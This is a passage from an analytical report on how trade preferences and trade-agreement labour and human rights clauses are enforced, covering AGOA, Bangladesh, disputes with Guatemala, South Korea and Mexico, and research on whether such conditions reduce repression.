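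Myanmar's case is harder to explain. Its army overthrew an elected government in February 2021 and has since killed thousands of civilians. Yet the 2026 regulation lists only Belarus and Cambodia as countries without some or all of their preferences. It also sets a 2027 threshold of 171,862 tonnes for EU rice imports from Myanmar, which imports must exceed by 45% before special limits apply. Myanmar kept all its tariff cuts after a coup, even though Cambodia had lost some for dissolving an opposition party. Withdrawing Myanmar's preferences would put garment workers' jobs at risk, but that was also true in Cambodia.

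### The African Growth and Opportunity Act

The African Growth and Opportunity Act (AGOA), which the US Congress passed in 2000, lets eligible countries in sub-Saharan Africa sell most of their goods to the United States duty-free. The president reviews each country's eligibility every year. A country must have established, or be making continual progress towards, the rule of law, political pluralism and the protection of workers' rights, and it must not commit gross violations of human rights. The president must remove a country that fails to make the necessary progress.

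The US conditions are broader than the EU's. They also cover barriers to American trade and investment, and they require that a country not undermine US national security or foreign policy interests. A removal may therefore have nothing to do with human rights, and a president who wants to spare an ally can cite many other factors.

Ethiopia lost its eligibility in January 2022 over abuses during the war in its Tigray region. Mali and Guinea lost theirs on the same day after coups, and Burkina Faso followed a year later. In January 2024 President Joe Biden removed four more countries. He cited gross human rights violations in the Central African Republic and in Uganda, which had passed a harsh new law against gay people. In Niger and Gabon, where soldiers had seized power, he cited a lack of progress on political pluralism and the rule of law.

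The United States withdrew trade benefits after the coups in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, while the EU apparently held no formal consultations over them. An annual review helps because somebody has to decide on every country by a fixed date, but it does not guarantee consistency. Chad, for example, kept its eligibility for US benefits after its army took power in 2021.

Countries have also regained their eligibility. Madagascar lost it after a coup in 2009 and regained it in 2014, after elections. Eswatini lost it in 2015 over laws that restricted unions and protests, amended several of them, and regained it in 2018. Eswatini is one of the clearer cases of a government changing its laws to recover a trade benefit. It probably did so because its clothing factories depended on the American market and the United States had told it which laws to change.

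Ethiopia has waited longer to return to AGOA. Its government signed a peace agreement with the Tigrayan leadership in November 2022, but in September 2026 the country was still outside the programme and its return was uncertain, according to allAfrica's *U.S. Congress Clears AGOA Extension Through 2028* (2026).

The programme itself has been less secure than its members' eligibility. Congress let AGOA lapse in 2025 and passed a one-year extension in February 2026 (allAfrica, *The U.S. Bought Time on AGOA. Now it Needs a Strategy*, 2026). In September the House approved a further extension by 370 votes to 48, and Law360's *US Extends Trade Programs With African Countries, Haiti* reports that President Donald Trump signed it. AGOA now runs until 31 December 2028, with no substantive changes to its rules. Elimian (2026), in *US-Africa trade pact extended*, called the extension an interim win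 for African governments.

Short extensions weaken the threat of removal. A clothing company that plans to run a factory for ten years cannot count on a benefit that may end in two, so the host government has less to lose by breaking the conditions. China offers duty-free access to the 53 African countries with which it has diplomatic relations, which gives their exporters another market if the United States withdraws its preferences.

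### Bangladesh and the wrong products

The United States also had a general preference scheme for developing countries, which Congress let expire at the end of 2020. President Barack Obama suspended Bangladesh from it in June 2013, two months after the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. American unions had been asking for a suspension over labour rights since 2007.

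The US scheme excluded most clothing, which made up the bulk of Bangladesh's exports to the United States, so the suspension affected less than 1% of those exports, mainly goods such as tobacco, ceramics and sports equipment. Tariffs on clothing from the garment factories whose safety had prompted the suspension did not change. American officials gave Bangladesh a list of reforms, including more building inspectors and easier registration of unions. Bangladesh carried out some of them but had not regained the benefits by the time the scheme expired.

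The suspension may still have embarrassed the government and worried foreign buyers, who were under pressure from their own customers after the disaster. The EU could have made a much stronger threat, because EBA let Bangladeshi clothing enter its market duty-free. Instead, it kept those preferences and negotiated labour and safety commitments with Bangladesh and the ILO.

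## Bringing a labour complaint: Guatemala, South Korea and Mexico

Tariff cuts in a negotiated trade agreement are a treaty right, so neither the United States nor the EU can withdraw them unilaterally, the way the EU withdrew Belarus's preferences. A government that thinks its partner is failing to protect workers has to use the agreement's labour chapter, which usually means consultations and, if they fail, a panel of outside experts.

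Governments have seldom taken labour disputes with trade partners as far as a ruling. The United States lost a case against Guatemala in 2017, nine years after unions had complained. The EU won part of a case against South Korea in 2021 but could not impose a penalty. The United States has since brought about 40 cases over individual workplaces in Mexico, under a faster procedure that members of Congress demanded because they doubted that disputes between governments were enough.

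### Guatemala: nine years to a ruling

In April 2008 the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and six Guatemalan unions filed a petition with the US Department of Labor. They argued that Guatemala was not enforcing its own labour laws, which it had promised to do in CAFTA-DR, the US trade agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic. The United States asked for consultations in July 2010 and for a panel in August 2011. The panel was in place by November 2012, but the two governments repeatedly suspended its work while they negotiated an 18-point enforcement plan and Guatemala tried to carry it out. The United States restarted the case in September 2014. The CAFTA-DR Arbitral Panel's final report, *In the Matter of Guatemala* (2017), came out in June of that year.

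The delay also weakened the case. The panel would consider only breaches that existed when the United States asked for a panel in August 2011, and most of the American allegations about poor labour inspections concerned later events. The panel upheld one of the inspection complaints it could examine, finding that inspectors had imposed no penalty on Fribo, a clothing manufacturer that obstructed them in 2007.

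The stronger claim was about the courts. When a Guatemalan employer illegally dismisses workers for trying to organise, a judge must order their reinstatement within 24 hours of the complaint and make sure the employer obeys. The panel accepted that courts had failed to enforce such orders for 74 workers at eight worksites, in one case for six years.

The United States still lost, because CAFTA-DR prohibits a failure to enforce labour laws only if it passes two tests. The failure must belong to a lasting or repeated pattern of conduct, which can consist of doing nothing, and it must happen in a way that affects trade between the member countries.

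On the first test, the panel looked for behaviour by courts or inspectors that was too similar or too prolonged to be a coincidence. The United States did not have to prove that Guatemala had acted deliberately. The panel could not judge the number of failures without context, because 30 missed inspections could be isolated lapses for an inspectorate that handles 20,000 complaints a year. It saw signs of a pattern, since the failures at the eight worksites resembled one another and the judges had ignored clear legal duties. But it thought that 74 workers was a small number over about five years. The panel left the question undecided and assumed for the sake of argument that the United States had passed the first test, because the US case failed on the second.

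The two governments disagreed about what "affecting trade" meant, and the panel rejected both readings. It decided that a failure affects trade if it "confers some competitive advantage on an employer or employers engaged in trade". Guatemala had wanted proof that its failures changed prices or trade flows. The panel considered this too strict because an employer might keep any savings as profit, exchange rates or the cost of materials could hide an effect on prices, and the panel could not order companies to disclose their accounts. The United States had argued that any failure that lowered an exporter's labour costs was enough, but the panel reasoned that some savings are too small or too brief to matter.

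The United States therefore had to show that an employer exported to another CAFTA-DR country or competed with imports from one, that the failure to enforce the law had helped the employer, and that the help was large enough to give the employer an advantage.

| Employer | Failure the panel accepted | Evidence of a trade advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Four port companies | Courts did not enforce orders to reinstate dismissed workers | No figures on how much port labour mattered to exporters' costs, and no proof that the companies passed on any savings |
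| Avandia, clothing | Nine months after a court ordered it to reinstate nine union leaders, seven were still out | Advantage proved |
| Fribo, clothing | 15 workers waited over three months for reinstatement, and seven never got their back pay | No evidence of the effect on union organising |
| Alianza, clothing | One worker was not reinstated | Too little to show an effect on the whole workforce |
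| Solesa, rubber | Two workers were not reinstated | No proof that Solesa itself exported to a CAFTA-DR country |

Avandia had dismissed the entire provisional leadership of a new union just as the union was trying to start collective bargaining. The panel had no direct evidence of how the dismissals affected the union, but it inferred that they had freed the company from the risk of having to bargain, and that this had lasted for a substantial period.

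Even that did not win the case, because the same conduct had to both form a recurring course of inaction and affect trade. The failure at Avandia affected trade, but it was a single failure. The eight failures together might have formed a recurring course of inaction, but the United States had not shown that they affected trade.

*Trade and labour linkages and the US–Guatemala panel report* (2021) describes the panel's interpretation of the trade test as relatively narrow. It was still broader than the one Guatemala wanted. The United States left large gaps in its evidence. The panel would have accepted rough estimates of costs, or a union organiser's statement about how the dismissals had affected recruitment, but the United States supplied neither. American officials probably thought they did not need such evidence because, on their interpretation, almost any saving on labour would meet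 the test. They had UN and ILO reports of widespread violations in Guatemala, but used them only to rebut Guatemala's arguments.

A better-prepared case might have won, but it would have needed evidence of several employers like Avandia, or proof that the courts' inaction was so widely known that other exporters felt free to break the law too.

The penalty would have been modest. Under CAFTA-DR, a government that loses a labour case and does not comply can be fined up to 15 million dollars a year, adjusted for inflation. The money goes into a fund for labour or environmental projects, which can include better enforcement in the losing country. The United States could have suspended tariff benefits only if Guatemala had refused to pay.

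### South Korea: a breach without a penalty

The EU's trade agreement with South Korea, which took effect provisionally in 2011, was its first with a chapter on labour and environmental standards. At the time, Korea had not ratified four of the eight fundamental ILO conventions, two on forced labour and two on the right to organise and bargain. It promised to make "continued and sustained efforts" to ratify them. It also promised to respect the underlying principles, including freedom of association, in its laws and practices.

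Korea made slow progress, and the EU was slow to respond. An advisory group of European unions, businesses and civil society organisations asked the European Commission to start formal consultations in 2014 and again in 2016. Both times the trade commissioner preferred informal talks. *Not That Assertive* (Nissen, 2022) reports an allegation that the Commission prioritised concluding an investment agreement with Korea. The European Parliament joined the calls for action in 2017, and the Commission finally requested consultations in December 2018. It asked for a panel in July 2019, and the panel reported on 20 January 2021.

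Korea objected that the complaint had nothing to do with trade. It doubted, for example, that difficulties facing chauffeurs could affect its trade with the EU. The EU relied on Article 13.4.3, which protects fundamental labour rights and has no trade test. It did not use another provision in the agreement, which is very like the one on which the United States had lost and has the same two tests. The panel agreed with the EU that the commitments in Article 13.4.3 were not limited to trade-related aspects of labour.

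Because of this choice, the EU did not need the kind of evidence that the United States had failed to produce. It mostly had to compare the text of Korea's trade union law with ILO principles, whereas the United States had to reconstruct events and costs at individual workplaces.

The panel found that several provisions of Korea's law violated freedom of association. The law's definition of "worker" could exclude some self-employed people, such as lorry drivers. The law could deny union status to an organisation that admitted anyone outside that definition, including some people who had been dismissed. It also required unions to choose officials from among their members, which in a company union could exclude anyone who no longer worked for the company. The panel rejected the EU's complaint about the procedure for registering unions.

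The EU also lost on ratification. Korea's promise to make continued efforts set no deadline for ratifying, and the panel held that those efforts did not have to be uninterrupted. In 2019 the Korean government announced a plan to ratify three of the conventions and sent the necessary bills to the National Assembly. The panel considered these steps tangible enough. Korea took them after the EU requested consultations, so the complaint may have prompted the progress that helped Korea defend itself, though Korea denied any connection.

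No trade penalty was available, because Article 13.16 of the agreement keeps disputes about the chapter out of the ordinary dispute procedure, which can lead to trade sanctions. The labour procedure ends with the panel's recommendations, and a committee of officials from both sides monitors their implementation. EU Law Live (2021) warned that the EU could struggle to get the ruling implemented if Korea refused or delayed.

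On 26 February 2021, five weeks after the report, Korea's National Assembly approved three of the four conventions: No. 29 on forced labour, No. 87 on freedom of association and No. 98 on the right to organise and bargain collectively. Korea completed the ratifications that April. It had still not ratified the fourth, No. 105 on the abolition of forced labour, in February 2022, when Commission officials discussed the case with the European Ombudsman (2022).

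The National Assembly had already amended the trade union law at the end of 2020. According to Asia Business Daily's *Expert Panel*, the Korean government said the panel had not taken this amendment into account. The European Commission's *Comments of the Commission on a request for information* says Korea changed some, but not all, of the provisions the panel had criticised.

The case reached the third stage of enforcement, a finding of breach, and could go no further towards a penalty, but Korea did change its law. Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, said the ruling showed "the effectiveness of our cooperation-based approach", according to a statement reproduced by EU Reporter. The European Trade Union Confederation drew the opposite conclusion in *Korea trade breach shows need for EU sanctions over labour violations*, complaining that Korea had made little progress in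 a decade. The European Economic and Social Committee quotes an ILO official as saying that several factors had created the momentum for ratification.

Nissen argues that the EU also made the case easier than it should have been. In its request for a panel, it dropped its complaints about collective bargaining and the right to strike, although the ILO had been raising problems with Korean strike law since 1995. Its examples were groups such as teachers and drivers, and it avoided naming big exporters such as Samsung and Hyundai. Nissen thinks this wasted the EU's best source of pressure, because those companies care about their reputation with European customers. A narrower case was easier to resolve, which helped the Commission claim that its approach worked.

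### The EU's 2022 decision on sanctions

In 2018 the Commission argued against adding sanctions to labour chapters. It doubted sanctions would produce lasting improvements, and it expected other countries to demand weaker obligations if the EU could enforce them with sanctions. After the Korean case it brought forward the policy review it had planned for 2023.

In June 2022 the Commission announced that future agreements could allow trade sanctions, as a last resort, for serious violations of the ILO's fundamental principles and rights at work or the Paris Agreement. A panel would first have to find a breach, and the losing government would have time to correct it. If it did not, the EU could temporarily suspend some of its trade benefits. Limiting sanctions to these commitments partly answered the concern that sanctions would lead to weaker obligations, because partners could still accept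 broad labour chapters without risking their tariff preferences over every provision.

The EU's agreement with New Zealand, in force since May 2024, was the first to include these sanctions. The EU does not appear to have used them, and New Zealand is an unlikely target because it has strong labour laws and independent unions.

The new policy did not change existing agreements, so Korea still faces no trade penalty under its labour chapter. Partners can also refuse the new terms. Negotiators had largely settled the labour chapter of the EU's agreement with Mercosur in 2019, and it keeps the older model, which has no sanctions.

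### Mexico: one factory at a time

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of 1994 had a separate labour agreement that relied mainly on cooperation. Its full dispute procedure covered only child labour, minimum wages and workplace safety, so a government could not use it to defend the right to form a union. The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced NAFTA in 2020, has a full labour chapter and a new rapid response mechanism. The mechanism lets the United States act against a single workplace in Mexico where workers cannot freely organise or bargain collectively.

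The mechanism covers manufacturing, services and mining, but not agriculture. The workplace must produce goods or services that the two countries trade, or that compete with the other country's products. Nobody has to show that the violation itself affected trade.

A case against a factory goes through these steps:

1. **Petition.** Anyone can file a complaint with the US government, and it usually comes from a Mexican union. A committee of US agencies has 30 days to decide whether there is enough credible evidence to proceed. The government can also start a case itself.
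2. **Review.** The United States asks Mexico to investigate. Mexico has 10 days to say whether it will, and must finish within 45 days of the request. Meanwhile, the United States can delay the final settlement of customs duties on the factory's goods, so importers do not know what they will owe.
3. **Remedy.** If Mexico confirms the violation, the two governments have 10 days to agree on a plan to correct it. The plan may include a new union vote, reinstatement or back pay.
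4. **Panel.** If Mexico finds no violation or the governments cannot agree on a remedy, the United States can ask for a panel of labour experts. The panel may inspect the factory, and it should give its decision within 30 days of the inspection.
5. **Penalty.** If the panel finds a violation, the United States can withdraw the factory's tariff benefits or impose other penalties on its goods or services. It can block the goods of some repeat offenders.

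The first case, in 2021, concerned a General Motors truck factory in Silao. Mexican inspectors had found destroyed ballots during a vote on the existing union's contract. The United States requested a review in May, and in July the two governments agreed on a new vote with outside observers. Workers rejected the contract in August and elected an independent union the following February. The governments resolved the case without a panel, and the factory kept its tariff benefits.

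### The record so far

The number of cases rose from two in 2021 and four in 2022 to 12 in 2023 and 13 in 2024. Opportimes' *The United States increases surveillance of labor reform in Mexico* (2025) reports six more by August 2025, which brings the total to 37. The Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, counts about 40 by August 2026, so new cases have slowed sharply, to perhaps three in a year.

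Many cases ended during Mexico's review or with an agreed plan. In March 2026, for example, the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) announced that it had resolved a case at a ThyssenKrupp plant that makes vehicle springs. Only six of the roughly 40 cases involved a panel. Three of the six panel requests came in December 2024, after the governments had failed to agree on remedies (Dupont, 2024, *U.S. files three more USMCA panel requests involving facilities in Mexico*).

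Mexico won the first panel ruling, in April 2024. The case concerned Grupo México's San Martín mine in Zacatecas, where a strike had begun in 2007, and the panel decided that it had no jurisdiction over a dispute that old. The decision was not published until May (Kagan, 2024, *Mexico prevails in first USMCA RRM panel decision*). As in the Guatemalan case, the timing of events mattered as much as the treatment of the workers.

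The United States had won two panel cases by March 2026. The second concerned Orla Mining's Camino Rojo, another mine in Zacatecas, where workers had complained of violence, including by known drug traffickers. The U.S. Department of Labor calls the case the second successful labour case under any trade agreement's dispute procedure (*US gets 2nd win in front of US-Mexico-Canada Agreement panel*), but that count leaves out the EU's partial win against Korea.

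The deadlines have not always held. The San Martín panel ruled about eight months after the American request. Wallace (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, describes remedies that the two governments announced in February 2026 for four workplaces. The oldest petition dated from October 2024, so it took more than 15 months to reach an agreed remedy, much longer than the deadlines imply but far less than the nine years in Guatemala.

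Complaining can also be dangerous. An expert board that Congress set up to monitor Mexico's reforms has documented violence, threats and blacklisting against workers involved in these cases, according to Inside Trade. The board wants stronger confidentiality for witnesses. A procedure that starts with a complaint will miss workplaces where people are too frightened to make one, so a factory with no cases against it may have some of the worst conditions.

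Assessments of the wider effect are mixed. In the American Economic Liberties Project's *First comprehensive review of USMCA labor cases shows tool delivered wins*, Benjamin Davis of the United Steelworkers union says the mechanism has had "some impact in some places" but has not significantly changed conditions for Mexico's working class. The US Trade Representative sees progress but considers enforcement insufficient and uneven, according to Opportimes' *Industrial policy in the USMCA includes the MLRR* (2026).

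### Why every case is against Mexico

Mexico can use the USMCA's rapid response labor mechanism against American workplaces, although Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico* describes it as applying only to Mexico. Mexico has never done so, and the conditions make it very difficult.

The United States can bring a claim when Mexican workers appear to have lost rights under Mexico's reformed labour law. Mexico can bring one only over a workplace that is already under an enforced order of the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles disputes over union rights. Suppose a factory in Ohio and a factory in Puebla each dismiss union organisers on the same day. The United States can ask Mexico to investigate as soon as it has credible evidence about the Puebla dismissals. Mexico has to wait until the American authorities have dealt with the Ohio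 case and obtained an enforced order, and by then the mechanism would add little.

Some members of Congress called these conditions "important safeguards" in 2019. One argument for treating the two countries differently is that Mexico had a specific problem with employer-controlled unions and had promised in the agreement to fix it through secret ballots and independent labour courts. But American employers also dismiss union organisers, and the conditions protect them even when the facts are the same as in a Mexican case. Canada and Mexico have their own mechanism, but there is none between the United States and Canada.

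### The 2026 joint review

The three governments had to review the USMCA in 2026 and decide whether to extend it for another 16 years. In July, Canada and Mexico supported an extension, but the United States did not agree to renew it "in its current form". The USMCA, including the rapid response mechanism, remains in force until 2036, and the three governments will review it every year until they agree to extend it or it expires.

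The United States and Mexico were still discussing labour issues in August. Washington had said it might seek better enforcement of Mexican labour law, and some outside observers wanted the mechanism to apply more effectively to workplaces in the United States and Canada. If the annual reviews drag on, Mexico may accept changes it dislikes to secure the rest of the agreement.

The United States has also acted outside the agreement's procedures. In June 2026, after an investigation under American trade law, the Trade Representative concluded that Canada and Mexico had failed to enforce the bans that the USMCA requires on importing goods made with forced labour. The United States imposed a 10% tariff, which both countries contest. It did not need a panel's approval to do so, which left Canada and Mexico with less protection than Guatemala or Korea had.

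### How the designs differ

| Design choice | Guatemala, CAFTA-DR | South Korea, EU agreement | Mexico, rapid response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complainant | Unions could petition, but the US government decided when to act | An advisory group could ask the Commission to act | Anyone can petition the US government |
| Target | The government | The government | One workplace |
| What the complaining side must prove | A repeated failure to enforce the law that gave an employer an advantage in trade | Laws or practices contrary to ILO principles | A denial of the right to organise or bargain at a covered workplace |
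| Time | 9 years from petition to ruling | 7 years from the advisory group's first request, 2 from the EU's formal one | 45 days for Mexico's review, but often much longer for a final result |
| Possible penalty | A capped fine, with lost tariff benefits if unpaid | None | Loss of tariff benefits, other penalties or blocked goods |

American negotiators applied the lesson of the Guatemala ruling in the USMCA. In ordinary labour disputes between governments, a panel now presumes that a failure to enforce labour law affects trade unless the accused government proves otherwise. The burden of proof on this point therefore falls on the government with better access to local companies and their records. Under this rule, Guatemala would have had to show that its port companies' savings gave exporters no advantage. The United States would still have had to prove a sustained or recurring failure,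 which the panel in the Guatemala dispute had difficulty finding in 74 cases.

The rapid response mechanism has no such requirement. The dismissals at Avandia were too few to win the case against Guatemala, but they would have been enough for a complaint if the factory had been in Mexico. The dismissals at Solesa would still not have qualified, because Solesa is a rubber plantation and the mechanism does not cover agriculture.

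Targeting a single workplace also makes the penalty easier to use. The employer that loses its tariff benefits is usually the one that can reinstate the workers or allow a new vote. Other exporters are unaffected, which mostly answers the objection that trade sanctions punish people uninvolved in the violation. But the workers could still lose their jobs if the factory lost its American customers. And a government whose laws are the problem, as Korea's were, may have little reason to change them if it can settle complaints one factory at a time.

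Opening a complaints procedure to the public does not guarantee labour complaints. The EU set up a central complaints office for trade agreements in 2020. By February 2022 it had received about 35 formal complaints, all about market access and none about labour or environmental commitments. Commission officials told the European Ombudsman that people might not know about the office, or might prefer to raise sensitive matters privately. The office accepted complaints only from people and organisations based in the EU, so a union in Korea or Vietnam would have needed a partner based there. Mexican unions, by contrast, can petition the US government directly, and they know that it has to respond.

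The US Congress also provided 180 million dollars over four years to help Mexico carry out its labour reform, and 30 million over eight years for monitoring, including labour attachés in Mexico. The Trump administration later cut the Labor Department's international funding and ended assistance projects in Mexico, although the department announced a new award of 23 million dollars in 2026. The cuts may have contributed to the fall in new cases, since unions that get less help are likely to file fewer petitions.

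Other countries could copy the procedure without getting the same results. Mexico sends most of its exports to the United States and had already passed a labour reform in 2019, so it had strong reasons to cooperate before any panel met. The United States also had enough bargaining power to persuade Mexico to accept factory inspections while largely exempting American factories. South Korea depended much less on the EU than Mexico did on the United States.

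## Testing whether conditions changed behaviour

South Korea ratified three labour conventions soon after losing part of a case brought by the EU, but it had started the process before the panel ruled. Measuring the complaint's effect would require knowing what Korea would have done without it. Researchers have tried to estimate the effect of values clauses in general, but they disagree about whether the clauses reduce repression at all.

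### Effect and selection

Governments choose which agreements to sign, which makes comparisons difficult. Researchers call this the selection problem. Suppose ten countries accept a human rights clause and ten refuse, and five years later there is less torture in the ten that accepted. The clause may have restrained their governments, or those governments may already have been reforming and seen little risk in accepting it.

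Spilker and Böhmelt (2012), in *The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited*, argue that selection accounts for the apparent benefit of enforceable clauses. A government that plans to keep abusing people would risk its reputation and trade benefits by accepting such a clause, so it should hold out for an agreement that offers the same tariff cuts without one. Enforceable clauses would then be most common among governments that were less likely to commit abuses anyway.

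The EU's practice does not fit this argument well. Since 1995 its policy has been to include the clause in every new trade and cooperation agreement, whatever the partner's record, so a repressive government may be unable to get an agreement without it. Governments with good records also object. Jung's 2025 working paper, *Illiberal Human Rights Norms in Trade and the Effectiveness of Western Conditionalities*, notes that Canada and Australia resisted the clause as irrelevant or insulting. And a repressive government may sign because it doubts that anyone will enforce the clause. The political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton reports in *Trading Human Rights* (2005) that repressive states joined agreements with enforceable standards almost as often as other states did.

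Selection also affects which cases end in a penalty. The EU tends to open consultations where it expects to succeed, which inflates its success rate. Threats that work early have the opposite effect, because they leave no sanction to count. In 1995, for example, trade unions campaigned against forced child labour in Pakistan, which received EU tariff preferences. The Commission considered an import ban but never imposed one, and Pakistan passed a law against child labour while the case was open. Hafner-Burton treats the law as a direct response to the investigation, but adds that putting it into practice remained a problem.

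### When a rarely used clause can deter

A clause deters a breach if the government expects to lose more from the breach than it gains:

chance of a finding × chance of a measure after a finding × cost of the measure > gain from the breach

The left side is the expected loss. The losses and gains are those of the people who make the decision, and the probabilities are their own estimates. Rulers do not value their power in euros, so any worked example is only an illustration.

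This example returns to Tavora, the invented country whose army jailed forty journalists, but at a point when its rulers are still deciding whether to make the arrests. All the numbers below are invented, and amounts are in millions of euros.

| Situation | Chance of a finding | Chance of a measure after a finding | Cost | Expected loss | Gain | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The EU often acts on a finding | 50% | 40% | 300 | 60 | 40 | Yes |
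| The EU seldom acts on a finding | 50% | 10% | 300 | 15 | 40 | No |
| Another lender replaces two thirds of the aid | 50% | 40% | 100 | 20 | 40 | No |
| The rulers expect to lose office if they leave the press free | 50% | 40% | 300 | 60 | 500 | No |

In the first situation the rulers leave the journalists alone, so the EU has nothing to punish, and the clause could work for twenty years without being used. In the second, the rulers arrest the journalists. If twenty governments faced the same odds and all of them made the arrests, the EU would adopt about one measure (20 × 0.5 × 0.1). The number of measures is therefore almost the same in both situations, even though there are no breaches in the first and twenty in the second.

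If a penalty would cost a government 300 million and a breach would gain it 40 million, the combined chance of a finding and a measure has to exceed about 13% (40 ÷ 300) to deter the breach. A clause can therefore deter even if the EU leaves most breaches unpunished. But when the rulers' survival is at stake, as in the last row, a penalty of 300 million would not be enough even if it were certain.

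The EU's record on coups shows how hard the condition can be to meet. The EU acted on most coups, yet soldiers in Niger and Guinea-Bissau seized power repeatedly. Officers planning a coup stand to gain control of a country and are not yet receiving the aid they might lose. Some officers may have dropped their plans because of the clause, but nobody can count them. The expected loss for other kinds of repression was much smaller because the EU seldom acted on them.

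Sanctions can also be more likely where they are less likely to work. *The Effectiveness of Political Conditionality as an Instrument of Democracy Promotion* (Dipama and Parlar Dal, 2015) summarises the political scientist Daniel Drezner's argument that governments are readier to sanction adversaries. Adversaries, however, are less willing to give in, because they expect more conflicts and do not want to look weak in them. In his account, allies give in more easily but seldom face sanctions.

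### Hard and soft standards

Hafner-Burton used data on 177 states from 1972 to 2002 to test whether enforceable human rights standards change states' behaviour more than unenforceable ones. She called a trade agreement's standards "hard" if the agreement's benefits formally depended on respecting them, and "soft" if the agreement only mentioned human rights. The treaty of the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa, for example, has soft standards because it recognises human rights but gives its members no way to penalise a violator such as Zimbabwe.

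Her main measure of repression was a scale from 1 to 5 covering political killings, torture, disappearances and detention without charge, based on Amnesty International's reports. She compared each state's memberships in one year with its repression the next, allowing for past repression, democracy, wealth, trade and several other factors.

States in agreements with hard standards were more likely to improve. For a state at level 4, where killings and torture are a common part of life, membership raised the chance of a better score the next year by about six percentage points, to roughly 50%. The chance of a worse score fell from 9% to 7%. Most of the states that improved moved by only one level. Ratifying the main UN treaties on civil rights and torture had no detectable effect.

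Hafner-Burton's estimates for hard and soft standards are too close together to show that one kind works better. The estimate for soft standards was slightly larger (−0.265 against −0.255, where a negative number means less repression). But it was less precise, so it was not statistically significant, the usual test of whether a result could easily be due to chance.

Her measure also records only whether a state belonged to an agreement with hard standards, not whether anyone had threatened to enforce them. And she defined trade agreements broadly enough to include unilateral preferences, which are much easier to withdraw than treaty benefits.

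Spilker and Böhmelt could not obtain the original data, so they built their own dataset of 174 countries and 249 trade agreements up to 2009. When they used Hafner-Burton's approach, they also found less repression under hard standards. Soft standards were, if anything, associated with slightly more repression, which supports her distinction between hard and soft standards better than her own figures do.

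They then tried to remove the effect of selection by matching each of the 1,377 country-years in which a state had a hard agreement with a country-year without one. The pairs were similar in trade, democracy and ratification of human rights treaties. In the matched data, the benefit of hard standards disappeared. The estimate had been −0.318 before matching. In four versions of the matched analysis, the estimates ranged from −0.123 to 0.191, and none was distinguishable from zero.

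This seriously challenges Hafner-Burton's result, but it does not prove that hard standards have no effect. The matched estimates are imprecise, and in three of the four versions the 95% margin of error still includes the benefit that Spilker and Böhmelt found before matching. Matching also cannot account for factors missing from the data, such as whether a new president already intended to reform the police.

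### Aid dependence and other trading partners

An average across all countries may hide an effect that exists only in some of them. Donno and Neureiter (2018), in *Can human rights conditionality reduce repression*, examined the EU's relations with developing countries and found that human rights clauses were associated with greater political freedom and less physical abuse only in countries that depended more heavily on EU aid. Enforcement in the ACP group also had more effect in those countries. They tested other explanations, including how legally binding the clause was and the country's strategic importance, and found little support for them.

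This fits the deterrence condition, because a government that relies on EU aid has more to lose. But dependence may also make a measure more likely. Crawford and Kacarska (2017), in *Aid sanctions and political conditionality*, report that in the 1990s donors mostly imposed aid sanctions where they had little to lose, especially in aid-dependent African countries. Governments there may have responded to the size of the threat, its credibility or both.

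Jung studied the opposite situation, in which a government has other partners to turn to. The data cover 134 EU agreements between 1991 and 2019 and include countries without one. Jung scored each country by the human rights records of its partners in regional trade agreements, giving more weight to deeper agreements. A high score means a country is closely tied to repressive partners, which can offer it trade without human rights conditions.

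Each extra point on this scale raised by about 19% the odds that trade talks with the EU would fail. That is evidence of selection, since some of the governments most likely to resist the EU's conditions never reach an agreement. It is weaker evidence that the clause caused the failures, because talks also break down over tariffs and politics.

Jung estimated the effect of an agreement by comparing each country that had one with a weighted mix of countries that did not, choosing the weights so that the two had followed similar paths beforehand. In countries with weaker ties to repressive partners, human rights scores rose by 0.16 points after an agreement, about a tenth of the typical spread between countries, but this rise was statistically significant only by a lenient standard. In countries with stronger ties, the rise was 0.12 points and could easily have been due to chance. The difference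 between the two groups is too small to show that they responded differently.

Jung also looked separately at agreements with stricter, more enforceable clauses. They did no better, with estimates of 0.02 and −0.08 points for the two groups, neither significant. If stricter wording reduced repression, these agreements should have had the largest effect.

Jung's two country examples have the same weakness as the averages. Kazakhstan, which has close ties to Russia and sells the EU energy, did no better after its 1999 agreement than a comparable mix of countries. Dominica did better than its comparison group after 2008. But it already had a fairly good record and had not executed anyone since 1986, so it looks like the kind of country that Spilker and Böhmelt expect to accept a clause and comply with it.

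### What happened after aid suspensions

Other researchers start with countries that lost aid and ask what their governments did next. In *Aid Suspensions as Coercive Tools?*, Portela (2007) examined seven suspensions that followed consultations under the Cotonou Agreement. The five against the Central African Republic, Côte d'Ivoire, Fiji, Haiti and Togo succeeded. Guinea had made only partial progress, and Zimbabwe had made none.

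That is a success rate of 71%, but Portela counted a suspension as successful if the EU was satisfied enough to resume aid, so the EU was judging its own policy. Burundi would also count as a success by this standard, although abuses continued there after the EU restored its aid. Portela herself doubts that an outside evaluator would have thought Guinea's progress justified restoring any of its aid.

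Some of the successes did not last. The EU fully resumed cooperation with Côte d'Ivoire in January 2002, but fighting broke out later that year and most of the new money never arrived. Fiji regained full cooperation in 2003, but by early 2007 the EU was holding consultations over another military takeover there. Portela concludes that consultations can help end an immediate crisis but do not repair weak institutions.

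It is also unclear how much the suspensions contributed. Researchers who study sanctions often score the outcome and the sanctions' contribution to it separately, but Portela combined the two. In the Central African Republic, the officers who had seized power were ready for a democratic transition from the start, so elections might well have followed without the loss of aid. Portela found that suspensions worked best where the EU was an important donor or trading partner and neighbouring countries supported its position, but Zimbabwe's neighbours backed Mugabe.

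Crawford's earlier study of four donors, which Crawford and Kacarska summarise, reached a much gloomier conclusion. It covered 29 countries that had lost some or all of their aid in the 1990s, and found that the sanctions had mostly failed to bring about democratic reform. Crawford blamed weak and partial sanctions more than the strength of the governments they targeted. Tougher sanctions might have worked, but donors had shown little willingness to impose them.

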